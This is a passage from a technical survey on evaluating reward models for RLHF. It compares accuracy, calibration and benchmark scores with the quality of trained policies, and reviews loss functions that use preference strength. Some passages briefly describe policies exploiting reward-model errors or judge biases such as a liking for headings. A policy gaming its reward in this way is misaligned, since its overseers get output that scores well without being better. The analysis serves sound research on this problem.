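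| Pair | True gap | Learned gap, Model C | Learned gap, Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | −4 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | −5 |

| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy on the three weakest pairs | 33% | 100% |
| Accuracy on the three strongest pairs | 100% | 33% |
| Lost reward per pair | 0.25 | 1.5 |
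| Pearson correlation | 0.77 | −0.73 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.77 | −0.43 |
| Calibration error (two bins, split at a learned gap of 2.5) | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| PDC | 0.48 | 1.00 |

Model D loses six times as much reward, yet it has a perfect PDC because all its gaps are the right size. It would push a policy strongly towards the worse response in the two pairs that matter most. *ResponseRank* presents the PDC as a complement to accuracy, but here the two together would still favour the wrong model. Either lost reward or accuracy by band would show the problem.

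### Measuring what a policy writes

A win rate is usually the number of wins plus half the ties, divided by the number of prompts. It depends on the opponent. Two policies that both beat a weak baseline 95% of the time may still differ a lot in quality, so comparing them directly is more informative.

A length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if both policies' answers were equally long. The usual method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with the difference in length as an input, and then sets that difference to zero. For example, a 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. If the length term contributes 0.3, removing it leaves 0.11, which is a win rate of about 53%. The correction can remove too much if the longer answers won because they contained something useful, and it doesn't remove other superficial advantages, such as headings or a confident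 tone.

A reference reward model is cheaper than human judges and gives a score instead of a verdict, so researchers can use it to track quality throughout training. However, the average score may stay the same when a policy starts writing many slightly better answers and a few terrible ones.

Best-of-n tests a reward model without training a policy. Researchers sample the responses once and reuse them for every reward model, so testing another model only requires scoring them. The selected responses have a KL divergence from the original policy of about $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, which is 1.8 for 16 samples and 2.5 for 32, so the test covers fairly mild optimisation. It also can't detect problems with the size of the learned reward gaps.

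Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, plot the true score of the response selected by the reward model as the number of samples rises from 1 to 32. They summarise the curve by its highest point, its final value and its average squared distance from the best available response. If the final value is well below the highest point, selection has started to exploit the reward model's errors. Many of the reward models they tested showed this drop on a set of Python problems.

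Full policy training is the most direct test, but its result also depends on the training algorithm, the KL penalty, the starting policy and when training stops. If researchers report the best checkpoint of each run, they measure how good a policy the reward model can produce, but a developer who can't identify that checkpoint may end up with a worse policy.

All of these measures except tests with checkable answers need a judge, and a judge trained on the same data as the policy can favour that policy. Suppose the annotators of a dataset liked answers with headings, whether or not the headings helped. A judge trained on their labels gives such answers an extra 0.4 points. One policy improves its content by 0.5 points and uses no headings. Another improves its content by 0.2 points but learns from the same labels to use headings everywhere. The judge gives the first policy 0.5 points and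 the second 0.6, so it wrongly ranks the second higher.

Adding more test prompts wouldn't reduce the judge's bias, since it is the same on every prompt. A second judge trained on the same labels would probably agree with the first, which could make the result look more reliable than it is. A useful check is to repeat the comparison with a judge from an unrelated source and have people read a sample of the answers on which the two judges disagree. The policies' training data also matters, because the judge's bias distorts the comparison most when only one policy has learned it.

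### Reward models with noisy labels

Wen and colleagues tested the link between accuracy and policy quality in an experiment where they controlled the true reward. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 105,000 comparisons, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards, giving 90 combinations.

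Regret requires knowing the best policy within a KL limit, which is hard to find. So they measured the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the expected true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the learned reward, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised for the true reward with the same settings. A value of 1 means the learned reward worked as well as the true one, and a negative value means it made the policy worse than $\pi_0$.

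The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench pairs and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 samples and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems harsh. Still, a small difference in accuracy is a poor reason to choose one reward model over another, since models with similar accuracy could differ a lot in regret. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten models, so they provide much less evidence than 90 independent tests would.

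The paper also works out what accuracy should imply in Gao and colleagues' simple case, where independent, normally distributed noise makes only a fixed fraction of any rise in learned reward a real improvement. Wen and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it also has an exact form:

$$\text{real fraction} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the number, not the policy. At 65% accuracy, about 21% of the rise in learned reward is real. At 75% it is 50%, and at 85% it is 79%. If this were the whole story, accuracy would be an excellent forecast, because each level of accuracy would correspond to exactly one fraction.

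Under the same assumptions, accuracy should rise with preference strength. A model with 75% overall accuracy has noise as large as the spread of true rewards. If that spread is 1, the model should rank 64% of pairs correctly when the true gap is 0.5 and 98% when it is 3. If a reward model does much worse than this on pairs with a large gap, its errors aren't independent noise, and its overall accuracy makes it look better than it is.

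Some combinations in the experiment departed from the predicted curve. True reward hardly fell with stronger best-of-n selection when the model trained on unflipped labels served as the true reward. When a model trained with 15% of its labels flipped was used instead, true reward eventually fell for nearly all of the learned rewards. This fall suggests that some of the errors were systematic.

### How the choice of test pairs changes the forecast

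Wen and colleagues then varied how they measured the reward models. In one comparison, they calculated several measures using five responses per prompt. The table shows each measure's Spearman correlation with the share of improvement achieved.

| Offline measure | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, two responses per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy, five responses per prompt | 0.656 | 0.671 |
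| Spearman correlation of scores | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.663 | 0.685 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

The score correlations compare the learned and true rewards of the five responses to each prompt. Pearson's correlation uses the size of the differences between rewards, but it predicted the results only slightly better than accuracy on the same responses, which uses only their order. Calibration error was nearly useless as a predictor, probably because multiplying all of a model's scores by the same positive number changes its calibration but not which response best-of-n selects. Without a KL penalty, this scaling doesn't change which policy is best either.

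More responses per prompt helped even when the total number of responses stayed the same. When the number of comparisons annotators had to make was fixed instead, the benefit shrank quickly for best-of-n and was not significant for PPO.

Using the policy's own responses as test data made less difference than one might expect. For PPO, responses from the policy's starting model gave the best forecast of the four sources (0.65, against 0.53 to 0.60 for the others), but for best-of-n they gave the worst (0.64, against 0.68 to 0.70). The source of the responses mattered much more for Razin and colleagues' reward models, but those were trained on different kinds of pairs. Wen and colleagues' models differed only in label noise, which would lower accuracy on responses from any source.

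The position of the test responses in the true ranking mattered more. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted results best when the preferred response came from the middle of the ranking and the rejected one from lower down. For PPO, it did so when the preferred response came from near the top and the rejected one from the middle. The team attributes this to PPO moving the policy further, which makes it depend more on how the reward model scores very good responses. These experiments support Zhang and colleagues' argument about the top of the reward scale, although they concern the position of the responses rather than the size of the gap between them.

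How well accuracy predicts results also depends on the prompts. With best-of-n, accuracy on coding prompts best predicted results on coding prompts (correlation 0.72), and accuracy on mathematics best predicted results on mathematics (0.61). With PPO, this pattern did not hold, and the correlation for mathematics was only 0.15. PPO trains a single policy on all the prompts, so an error on one kind of prompt can affect answers to another.

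A moderate KL penalty seemed to make PPO more predictable. The correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a coefficient of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 at 0.10. But the main experiment, which also had no penalty, gave 0.61, so some of these differences are probably noise.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They used QA-Feedback, a dataset of long answers to ambiguous factual questions, with 3,853 training examples. Their reward models were based on Longformer, an older network designed for long texts, and assessed answers' relevance, factuality and completeness. The policies were three sizes of T5, a language model family that predates current chatbots.

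The team stopped training the reward models at different points, from 2 steps to several thousand, to get models of different accuracy. The completeness models ranged from 44% to 70% accuracy. The team then trained policies with PPO and interrupted any run in which the policy moved too far from its starting point. They report that reward models of intermediate accuracy produced the best policies for all three tasks and all three policy sizes.

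The judges were three other reward models, which the paper describes as independent and highly accurate. Their measured accuracy was 69.6% for relevance, 77.8% for factuality and 70.9% for completeness, hardly better than the 69%, 77% and 70% of the most accurate reward models under test. If the judges and the tested models shared training data, the bias would probably favour policies trained on the most accurate reward models, since those models would resemble the judges most. Shared bias therefore isn't an obvious explanation for the paradox, but judges this inaccurate could easily miss small differences between policies.

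Chance is a more serious concern. If ten reward models were equally useful and their policies differed only because of random variation between training runs, there would be an 80% chance that the best policy came from a model that was neither the most nor the least accurate. Across nine independent combinations of task and policy size, there would be a 39% chance that the most accurate model never produced the best policy. To show that extra accuracy does harm, an experiment would need several runs with each reward model and a consistent decline in policy quality at the highest accuracies.

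Accuracy also wasn't the only difference between the reward models. A model stopped after a few steps has learned smaller reward gaps than one trained for thousands, and has had less chance to memorise labels, so its rewards would affect the policy differently even at the same accuracy. Chen and colleagues suspect that highly accurate models overfit. But ordinary overfitting should lower accuracy on held-out examples, so this would have to be a kind that doesn't show up on the test set.

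They also compared the rewards that the best reward model and the most accurate one gave the smallest T5 policy during training. The best model's rewards were higher on average and more variable for relevance, higher but less variable for factuality, and lower but more variable for completeness. Reward variance might explain the results for relevance and completeness, but no single explanation fits all three tasks.

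The team acknowledges that it used one specialised dataset, one reward-model architecture and small policies. The result is a good reason not to assume that the most accurate reward model will train the best policy, but it's much weaker evidence that developers should aim for moderate accuracy.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues ran the most realistic of these experiments to build a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They sampled 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts and scored them with nine reward models. For each reward model, they paired its highest-scored response to each prompt with one from a randomly chosen rank, then trained a policy on these pairs with DPO. They put the policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers, and collected 12,190 votes over six days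 in September 2024.

The table compares the policies' Arena scores with one of the benchmark's offline measures, the reward models' average accuracy on pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correctness (%) | Arena score of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
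| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| *Starting policy, no further training* | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models did not improve the policy. The best policy scored 44 points higher than the worst, which on the usual scale means it would beat the worst about 56% of the time. The policy trained with the largest reward model, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

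Accuracy predicted the policies' results best overall, particularly accuracy on a separate set of 16,038 human preference pairs, for which Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results. The team had chosen popular models with high RewardBench scores, so the scores varied little, and the negative correlation doesn't mean that RewardBench would fail to distinguish a good reward model from a terrible one.

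They also used the reward models to rank 20 chatbots and compared each ranking with one based on human votes. Agreement with the human ranking had almost no correlation with the quality of the trained policies. A reward model can correctly rank chatbots by the average quality of their answers while often choosing wrongly between two individual answers, and DPO training depends on those individual choices.

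A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories seemed especially informative. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team summarised each model by its accuracy near the bottom of its range across categories (such as coding or hard prompts) instead of by its average. They suggest that policy training can exploit a weakness in any one category.

Nine policies are too few to establish any of this firmly. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the team examined 12 measures in 12 domains, so the best result would look good partly by chance. The figures in the table have a correlation of about 0.6, which drops to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

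The experiment also couldn't show whether the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores matters. Each reward model only chose and labelled the training pairs, which depends on the order of its scores, and DPO didn't use the scores. It therefore makes sense that accuracy would predict generation quality well in this setting.

When the team corrected the Arena scores for style, the forecasts from human preference pairs became slightly worse, while those from the correctness pairs stayed the same. Human preference accuracy may therefore seem successful partly because the Arena's voters and the people who labelled the test pairs have similar tastes in style. This is the same problem as a bias shared by judge and policy, except that here the offline measure and the judge share it.

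### Best-of-n is easier to forecast than training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real users. In most categories the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark.

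One category, Ties, measures the size of score gaps as well as their direction. Its prompts have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The score depends partly on whether every correct answer beats every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that scores "red" 3.0, "green" 2.6 and a wrong answer 1.0 passes both tests. If it scores "green" 1.2 instead, the ranking is still right, but a policy would gain much more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than by switching from the wrong answer to "green".

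Malik and colleagues scored 113 reward models on the benchmark, then used each to select among 16 responses from a small open model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven standard tests. Average benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average test performance after selection. Of the benchmark's categories, Factuality predicted performance best. Ties had a lower correlation, but most of the seven tests check whether an answer is correct, so they wouldn't detect a reward model with arbitrary preferences among correct answers.

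Results from other benchmarks also indicate that accuracy is useful for best-of-n. *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models detect subtle errors and resist the influence of style, found that higher-scoring reward models gave larger gains on code and mathematics when selecting among responses from a 13-billion-parameter model. Zhou and colleagues' RMB (2024) also includes sets of more than two responses and examines best-of-n results. Malik and colleagues, comparing benchmarks, write that RMB measures agreement with human or AI preferences, whereas their own benchmark measures correctness. Gui and colleagues' 2026 audit found that ordinary accuracy identified most of the reward models that made best-of-n worse.

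Benchmark scores were much less useful for predicting the results of policy training. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO using 17 of the reward models, and averaged each policy's results over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data scored 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

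Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu 3 but had different later training. Reward models trained on preference prompts unlike those used for PPO also did worse. The problem remained when the team repeated some of these runs with a weaker KL penalty. Scores on other benchmarks also predicted best-of-n results well but PPO results poorly. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own starting model, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

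The team reported the best checkpoint from each set of PPO runs, which may explain part of the plateau. A policy trained with a less accurate reward model might reach the same peak but decline sooner, as in Razin and colleagues' longer runs. A best-checkpoint score wouldn't show the earlier decline.

These results also limit how much a researcher can conclude from a benchmark score alone. *ResponseRank*, for example, evaluates its language reward models on RewardBench 2 and cites the benchmark's strong correlation with later performance. That correlation was measured with best-of-n sampling, so a higher score is good evidence that a reward model will select better responses, but weaker evidence that training with it will produce a better policy.

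### Are errors on strong pairs the reason?

There is fairly good evidence, from several teams using different designs, that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policies trained with it. But none of these four studies measured accuracy separately on weak and strong pairs and compared the results with policy quality, so they don't show whether the reward models that led to disappointing policies had made more of their errors on strong pairs.

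Malik and colleagues found large differences depending on which model the reward model started from, and Wen and colleagues found that the prompts and the responses' positions in the true ranking mattered. Any of these factors could make accuracy misleading even if all preference pairs had the same true gap.

Wen and colleagues found that Pearson's correlation was hardly a better predictor than accuracy. This is only weak evidence against preference strength as an explanation, because their design made a large difference between the two measures unlikely. Randomly flipping labels moves each pair's preference probability towards 50% without changing which response is more likely to win. With enough data, all ten reward models would therefore learn the same ranking, and with limited data their extra errors should fall mostly on close pairs. Accuracy and lost reward would then rank the models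 in much the same way.

An experiment in *ResponseRank* offers some evidence that gap size can matter when accuracy doesn't change. The paper trained simulated agents on rewards learned from either ordinary comparisons or comparisons ranked by strength. In a task where a car merges onto a motorway, the two reward models had similar accuracy, but the agents trained on strength information did better at every noise level tested (12.1 against 11.6 with no noise). Each setting had only five runs, and many of the differences across the paper's four tasks were within the margin of error. The result also doesn't show whether better rankings of strong pairs or better-sized gaps caused the improvement.

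Whitfill and Slocum's results are more relevant to whether weighted accuracy predicts generation quality, since their method's advantage on held-out pairs was larger when they weighted each pair by its stated value. But they compared only two methods on those labels, which is too few to establish a general relationship.

A direct test would need a few dozen reward models that err on different kinds of pairs. Researchers could train some mostly on weak pairs and others mostly on strong ones, starting from the same model and using the same prompts. They would measure each model's accuracy on weak and strong pairs of the starting policy's responses, train a policy on each model with several seeds, and use both accuracies to predict the gain in true reward. If accuracy is misleading because of errors on strong pairs, a point of accuracy on strong pairs should predict a larger gain than a point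 on weak pairs. The prediction should also include reward variance, because models trained on strong pairs may learn wider gaps between rewards.

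## Loss functions that take preference strength into account

Choosing different training pairs is one way to get reward models that err in different places. Another is to keep all the pairs and change the loss, so that strong and weak preferences affect the model differently. Suppose annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). Write $m$ for this rating and $\Delta$ for the learned gap. A developer can subtract $m$ inside the sigmoid, as a margin term, or multiply the loss by it, as a weight:

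$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{weight}} = -m\log\sigma(\Delta)$$

The standard loss widens a pair's gap with a force of $\sigma(-\Delta)$. A margin changes this to $\sigma(m-\Delta)$ and a weight changes it to $m\,\sigma(-\Delta)$. For a strength of 3, the forces are:

| Learned gap | Standard loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
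| −2 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 2.64 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Weighting the loss by preference strength mostly helps the model correct strongly preferred pairs that it ranks wrongly, while adding a margin mostly keeps widening the reward gap on those it already ranks correctly. At a reward gap of 4, the gradient from the margin loss is five times that from the weighted loss.

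A developer can change the learning rate, so the relative force of strong and weak pairs matters more than their absolute force. Weighting the loss by preference strength always gives a pair of strength 3 three times the force of a pair of strength 1 with the same learned gap. With margins, the ratio is 1.3 when both gaps are 0 and 5.7 when both are 4. Margins therefore emphasise strong preferences late in training, when the standard loss has nearly stopped changing the gaps.

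The two losses also have different ideal gaps. Suppose 95% of annotators prefer one response, and everyone rates the difference as 3 whichever response they prefer. Under the standard loss, the ideal gap is the log-odds, 2.9. A weight of 3 scales the loss equally for both preferences, so the ideal gap stays at 2.9, but a margin of 3 raises it to 5.9. If $\beta$ is 1, this larger gap would multiply the odds that a policy trained with a KL penalty writes the better response by a further factor of about 19. Accuracy would be the same under all three losses.

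Using a weight instead of a margin can change which response ranks higher when annotators who disagree also differ in how strongly they feel. Suppose 60% of annotators call response A slightly better and 40% call response B much better. The standard loss puts A ahead by 0.41, and a margin leaves it ahead by 0.40. Weighting slight preferences by 1 and strong ones by 3 puts B ahead by 0.69, because B's supporters then contribute twice as much in total ($0.4 \times 3$ against $0.6 \times 1$). The weighted model would match only 40% of these labels, but it would choose the response with the higher average value if the ratings measure value correctly. A weight can therefore reduce both accuracy and lost reward, but only if each annotator's rating enters the loss separately.

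### Margins in Llama 2 and weights in HelpSteer2

For *Llama 2*, Meta's annotators rated their chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (or unsure), and the reward model's margin was larger for stronger preferences. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of margins was 3, 2, 1 and 0. Meta found that the margin could improve the helpfulness reward model's accuracy, especially on pairs whose responses were easier to tell apart.

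The finished helpfulness model correctly ranked 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs in its own test set, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.9% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.7% of the pairs with the weakest preferences. Its average was 63.2%, but it was fairly reliable on the most distinct pairs and barely better than guessing on the least distinct. The safety model had an even wider range, from 94.3% to 55.3%. The team says that accuracy on the more distinct pairs matters most for improving the chat model. It also says that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chat model, but later experiments have contradicted this. The team reports that the margin itself improves accuracy, but not that it improves the text a policy writes.

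Meta later dropped the term in Llama 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to diminishing improvements after scaling. One possible reason is that a larger dataset contains more pairs that resemble each other, and the consistency of their labels already provides some information about preference strength. If so, explicit ratings should help most when comparisons are scarce. The textbook adds that developers have no standard way of using preference strength and that most discard it.

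Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the weighted loss as "scaled Bradley-Terry" in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They pointed out that it is like sampling strong pairs more often, and that it doesn't assume the reward gap must be at least as large as the rating. They compared it with the standard and margin losses by training reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on 6,766 pairs, using strength ratings of 1 to 3 as the margins or weights. Each pair's rating was an average over annotators, and they had removed pairs whose average rounded to zero, so the comparison included no near-ties.

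The table shows RewardBench scores. The reward model in the last column started from one that the team had trained to predict helpfulness ratings.

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall, from ratings model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Weight | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 93.7 |

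Weighting had the best overall score with both starting points, but the differences are small and the table has no error bars. Among the three models trained from scratch, the one with the standard loss was best on reasoning. Adding the margin raised the safety score by four points and lowered the reasoning score by three, so it changed which pairs the model got right without improving the total.

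Wang and colleagues trained a policy that scored 85.0 on Arena-Hard and led that benchmark in October 2024. But they trained it with their final reward model, which combined the weighted loss, the helpfulness starting point and a further adjustment to the model's parameters. They compared the three losses only on accuracy. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) nevertheless cites that comparison as the reason for training its reward models with the weighted loss.

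Chittepu and colleagues' results are less favourable to weighting. Their weighted DPO variant was also the most accurate of the simple losses, but it had the lowest win rate over plain DPO. So the two papers agree on accuracy, and weighting does worse only on generation quality, which Wang and colleagues didn't compare.

The forces in the first table may explain the low win rate. In DPO, a wider gap means the policy has shifted further towards the preferred response. On strong pairs, a loss with a margin keeps shifting the policy after a weighted loss has almost stopped, so a weighted loss might need longer training. After a second pass through the data, the weighted variant was ahead of the one whose margin grows with strength. The low win rate may therefore reflect the length of training as much as the choice of loss. It also comes from DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't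 show how a policy would do with a separate reward model trained on a weighted loss.

### A scale for every pair

Margins and weights both require strength ratings. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead use ordinary labels and give each pair its own scale, $\tau$, which the training algorithm sets:

$$\ell(\Delta,\tau) = -\tau\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right) + \rho\,\tau, \qquad \tau_0 \le \tau \le \tau_{\max}$$

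The constant $\rho$ is negative in the case of interest, so its term lowers the loss as the scale grows, while the first term raises the loss for a large scale when the gap is small. At each training step, the algorithm computes the pair's learned gap, finds the best $\tau$ for that gap with a few steps of Newton's method, and then updates the reward model with $\tau$ held fixed. Policy training uses only the finished reward model, not the scales.

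The derivative of the loss with respect to the scale $\tau$ is $H + \rho$, where $H$ is the entropy of the preference probability $\sigma(\Delta/\tau)$. Entropy measures uncertainty, so it is highest when the probability is 50% and falls to zero at 0% or 100%. With $\rho = -0.5$, the derivative is zero when the probability is about 80% or 20%, which means that $|\Delta|/\tau$ is about 1.39. The best scale is therefore the size of the gap divided by 1.39, unless that falls outside the bounds.

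The force that widens the gap is $\sigma(-\Delta/\tau)$. With $\tau$ bounded between 0.1 and 5, this force is 0.20 for every correctly ranked pair with a gap between about 0.14 and 6.9. Under the standard loss, it drops from 0.47 to 0.001 over the same range. Adaptive scaling therefore widens small gaps more slowly than the standard loss does. Like a margin, it also keeps widening large gaps after the standard loss has almost stopped.

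Hong and colleagues also work out where training should end up if $p$ is the true share of people who prefer a response. The optimal gap is

$$\Delta^* = \tau^*\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $\tau^*$ is the lower bound if the entropy of $p$ plus $\rho$ is positive, and the upper bound if it is negative. With the same settings, a 55% preference gets the lower bound, and its optimal gap is 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. A 99% preference gets the upper bound and a gap of 5 × 4.6 = 23.

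| Share preferring the response | Standard loss | Adaptive loss | Quadratic variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 79% | 1.3 | 0.13 | 1.2 |
| 81% | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 23 | 15 |

A weakness of this formula is the jump between 79% and 81%, where two pairs with almost the same preference strength get gaps that differ by a factor of more than 50. Hong and colleagues also present a variant with a quadratic penalty on $\tau$, which removes the jump and the need for an upper bound. The last column shows the gaps for this variant with a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

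In a simulated robot task with known true rewards, scales rose steadily with preference strength. The learned reward gaps were smaller on weak pairs and larger on strong ones than with the standard loss. On Stiennon and colleagues' summary comparisons, scales also rose with annotators' confidence, even though the method had not used the confidence ratings. One pair with a large scale contained a clear summary and a nonsensical one, while a pair with a small scale contained two nearly identical summaries, much like the gymnastics and video-game pairs.

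But the scale depends only on the size of the gap the model has already learned, so it isn't an independent measure of preference strength. A pair the model ranks backwards by 4 gets the same scale as a pair it ranks correctly by 4. If the model has confidently learned a superficial cue, such as length, adaptive scaling will keep widening the gaps that cue produces.

### What happens when developers select by accuracy

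Hong and colleagues tested their reward models by using them to train agents with PPO on three simulated robots. They labeled the comparisons using the true reward. They chose the settings for each loss twice, once by the agent's return and once by the reward model's accuracy. The return is the true reward that the agent collects in an episode.

| Robot | Loss | Return, chosen by return | Accuracy (%) | Return, chosen by accuracy | Accuracy (%) |
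|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 2,724 | 89.09 | 2,621 | 89.41 |
| HalfCheetah | Adaptive | 2,875 | 89.46 | 2,865 | 90.75 |
| Ant | Standard | 2,918 | 85.57 | 2,751 | 87.93 |
| Ant | Adaptive | 3,177 | 85.48 | 3,009 | 89.23 |
| Hopper | Standard | 1,325 | 92.08 | 745 | 93.18 |
| Hopper | Adaptive | 1,692 | 91.36 | 1,135 | 93.26 |

In the Hopper results, choosing the standard loss's settings by accuracy would gain 1.1 percentage points of accuracy but lose 44% of the return. The only difference the team lists is that the more accurate setting trained the reward model for three epochs per round instead of five. Longer training presumably widened the reward gaps and slightly increased ranking errors. Two of Chittepu and colleagues' DPO variants also lost accuracy but produced better text after longer training.

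Selecting by accuracy can never beat selecting by return when the final measure is return, so some loss was to be expected. The accuracy figures also come from different tests, because each reward model was evaluated on pairs sampled from its own agent's behaviour. An agent that behaves badly might generate pairs that are easier to rank, which would make its reward model look more accurate. The team averaged accuracy over only the first million of three million steps.

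Hong and colleagues argue that their loss makes accuracy a more reliable basis for selection. The adaptive loss gave higher returns under both selection methods, but it didn't solve the selection problem. On Hopper, its return fell by 557 points, almost as much as the standard loss's 580, although the percentage drop was smaller (33% against 44%). On Ant, both losses fell by 5 to 6%. The adaptive loss clearly reduced the drop only on HalfCheetah.

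When the team repeated the experiment with 25-step segments instead of single steps, the return on Hopper fell much less with the standard loss, from 883 to 797. With the adaptive loss, both criteria gave the same return, 1,026. But on HalfCheetah, the return now fell by 3% with the adaptive loss and by less than 1% with the standard loss. The tests repeatedly show that the most accurate reward model does not always train the best agent, but they give much weaker support to the claim that adaptive scaling fixes this.

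Another problem with comparing the two losses at their best is that the adaptive loss has extra settings. The team searched two upper bounds and three penalty values, so if they tried every combination, the adaptive loss had six times as many chances to produce a lucky run. However, they averaged returns over ten seeds, which reduces the effect of luck, and the adaptive loss was ahead at every percentile of those seeds.

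For language, the team added adaptive scaling to DPO and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on summaries and on Anthropic's dialogues. Claude 2 judged the answers to 800 test prompts per task, and an answer counted as a win only if Claude 2 preferred it in both presentation orders. Adaptive DPO had the highest win rate over the starting policy on both tasks, and its accuracy was similar to that of the other methods. When the team instead chose each method's settings by accuracy, adaptive DPO still had a clearly higher win rate than plain DPO.

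The quadratic variant is a small example of the trade-off. On dialogue, it had a higher win rate than plain DPO (56.0% against 53.4%) but slightly lower accuracy (53.6% against 54.4%). With 800 prompts, however, a 2.6-point difference in win rate is within the margin of error.

### Learning the thresholds between ratings

A developer who uses margins or weights has to decide how much stronger "much better" is than "slightly better". Giving them the values 3 and 1 assumes a difference in strength that annotators never specified. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn this difference from the data with ordinal regression, a statistical method for predicting ordered categories.

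Suppose there are seven possible labels, from −3 (the second response is much better) through 0 (about equal) to 3 (the first is much better). The model places thresholds along the line of possible learned gaps, and each interval between thresholds corresponds to a label. In the symmetric version, the thresholds are $\pm\zeta_1$, $\pm\zeta_2$ and $\pm\zeta_3$. Annotators don't apply them perfectly, so a gap of $\Delta$ gives each positive label $k$ the probability

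$$P(k) = \sigma(\zeta_{k+1}-\Delta) - \sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta), \qquad \zeta_4 = \infty$$

For example, if the thresholds are 0.5, 2 and 4 and the learned gap is 2.5, the model assigns a probability of 44% to "better", 26% to "slightly better", 18% to "much better" and 7% to "about equal". The remaining 5% goes to labels that favour the other response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the label the annotator gave. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to reduce this loss.

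In this example, training widens the gap if the annotator chose "much better" and narrows it if they chose "slightly better". With margins or weights, training always widens the gap in favour of the preferred response. Ordinal regression therefore addresses the problem of weak pairs with single labels, where the standard loss can keep widening the gap without limit.

The top label has no upper threshold, though, so the score gaps for pairs with that label can still grow. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model fits every training label, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss. They prevent this by penalizing large thresholds.

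They trained reward models from three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, giving six combinations. For comparison, they used a margin, a weight, and soft labels, which turn each rating into a probability. For example, "much better" might become 95% and "slightly better" 75%. The ideal gap between the two responses' rewards is the log-odds of that probability, which is 2.9 for 95% and 1.1 for 75%. The table shows the published scores averaged over the six combinations.

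| Loss | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
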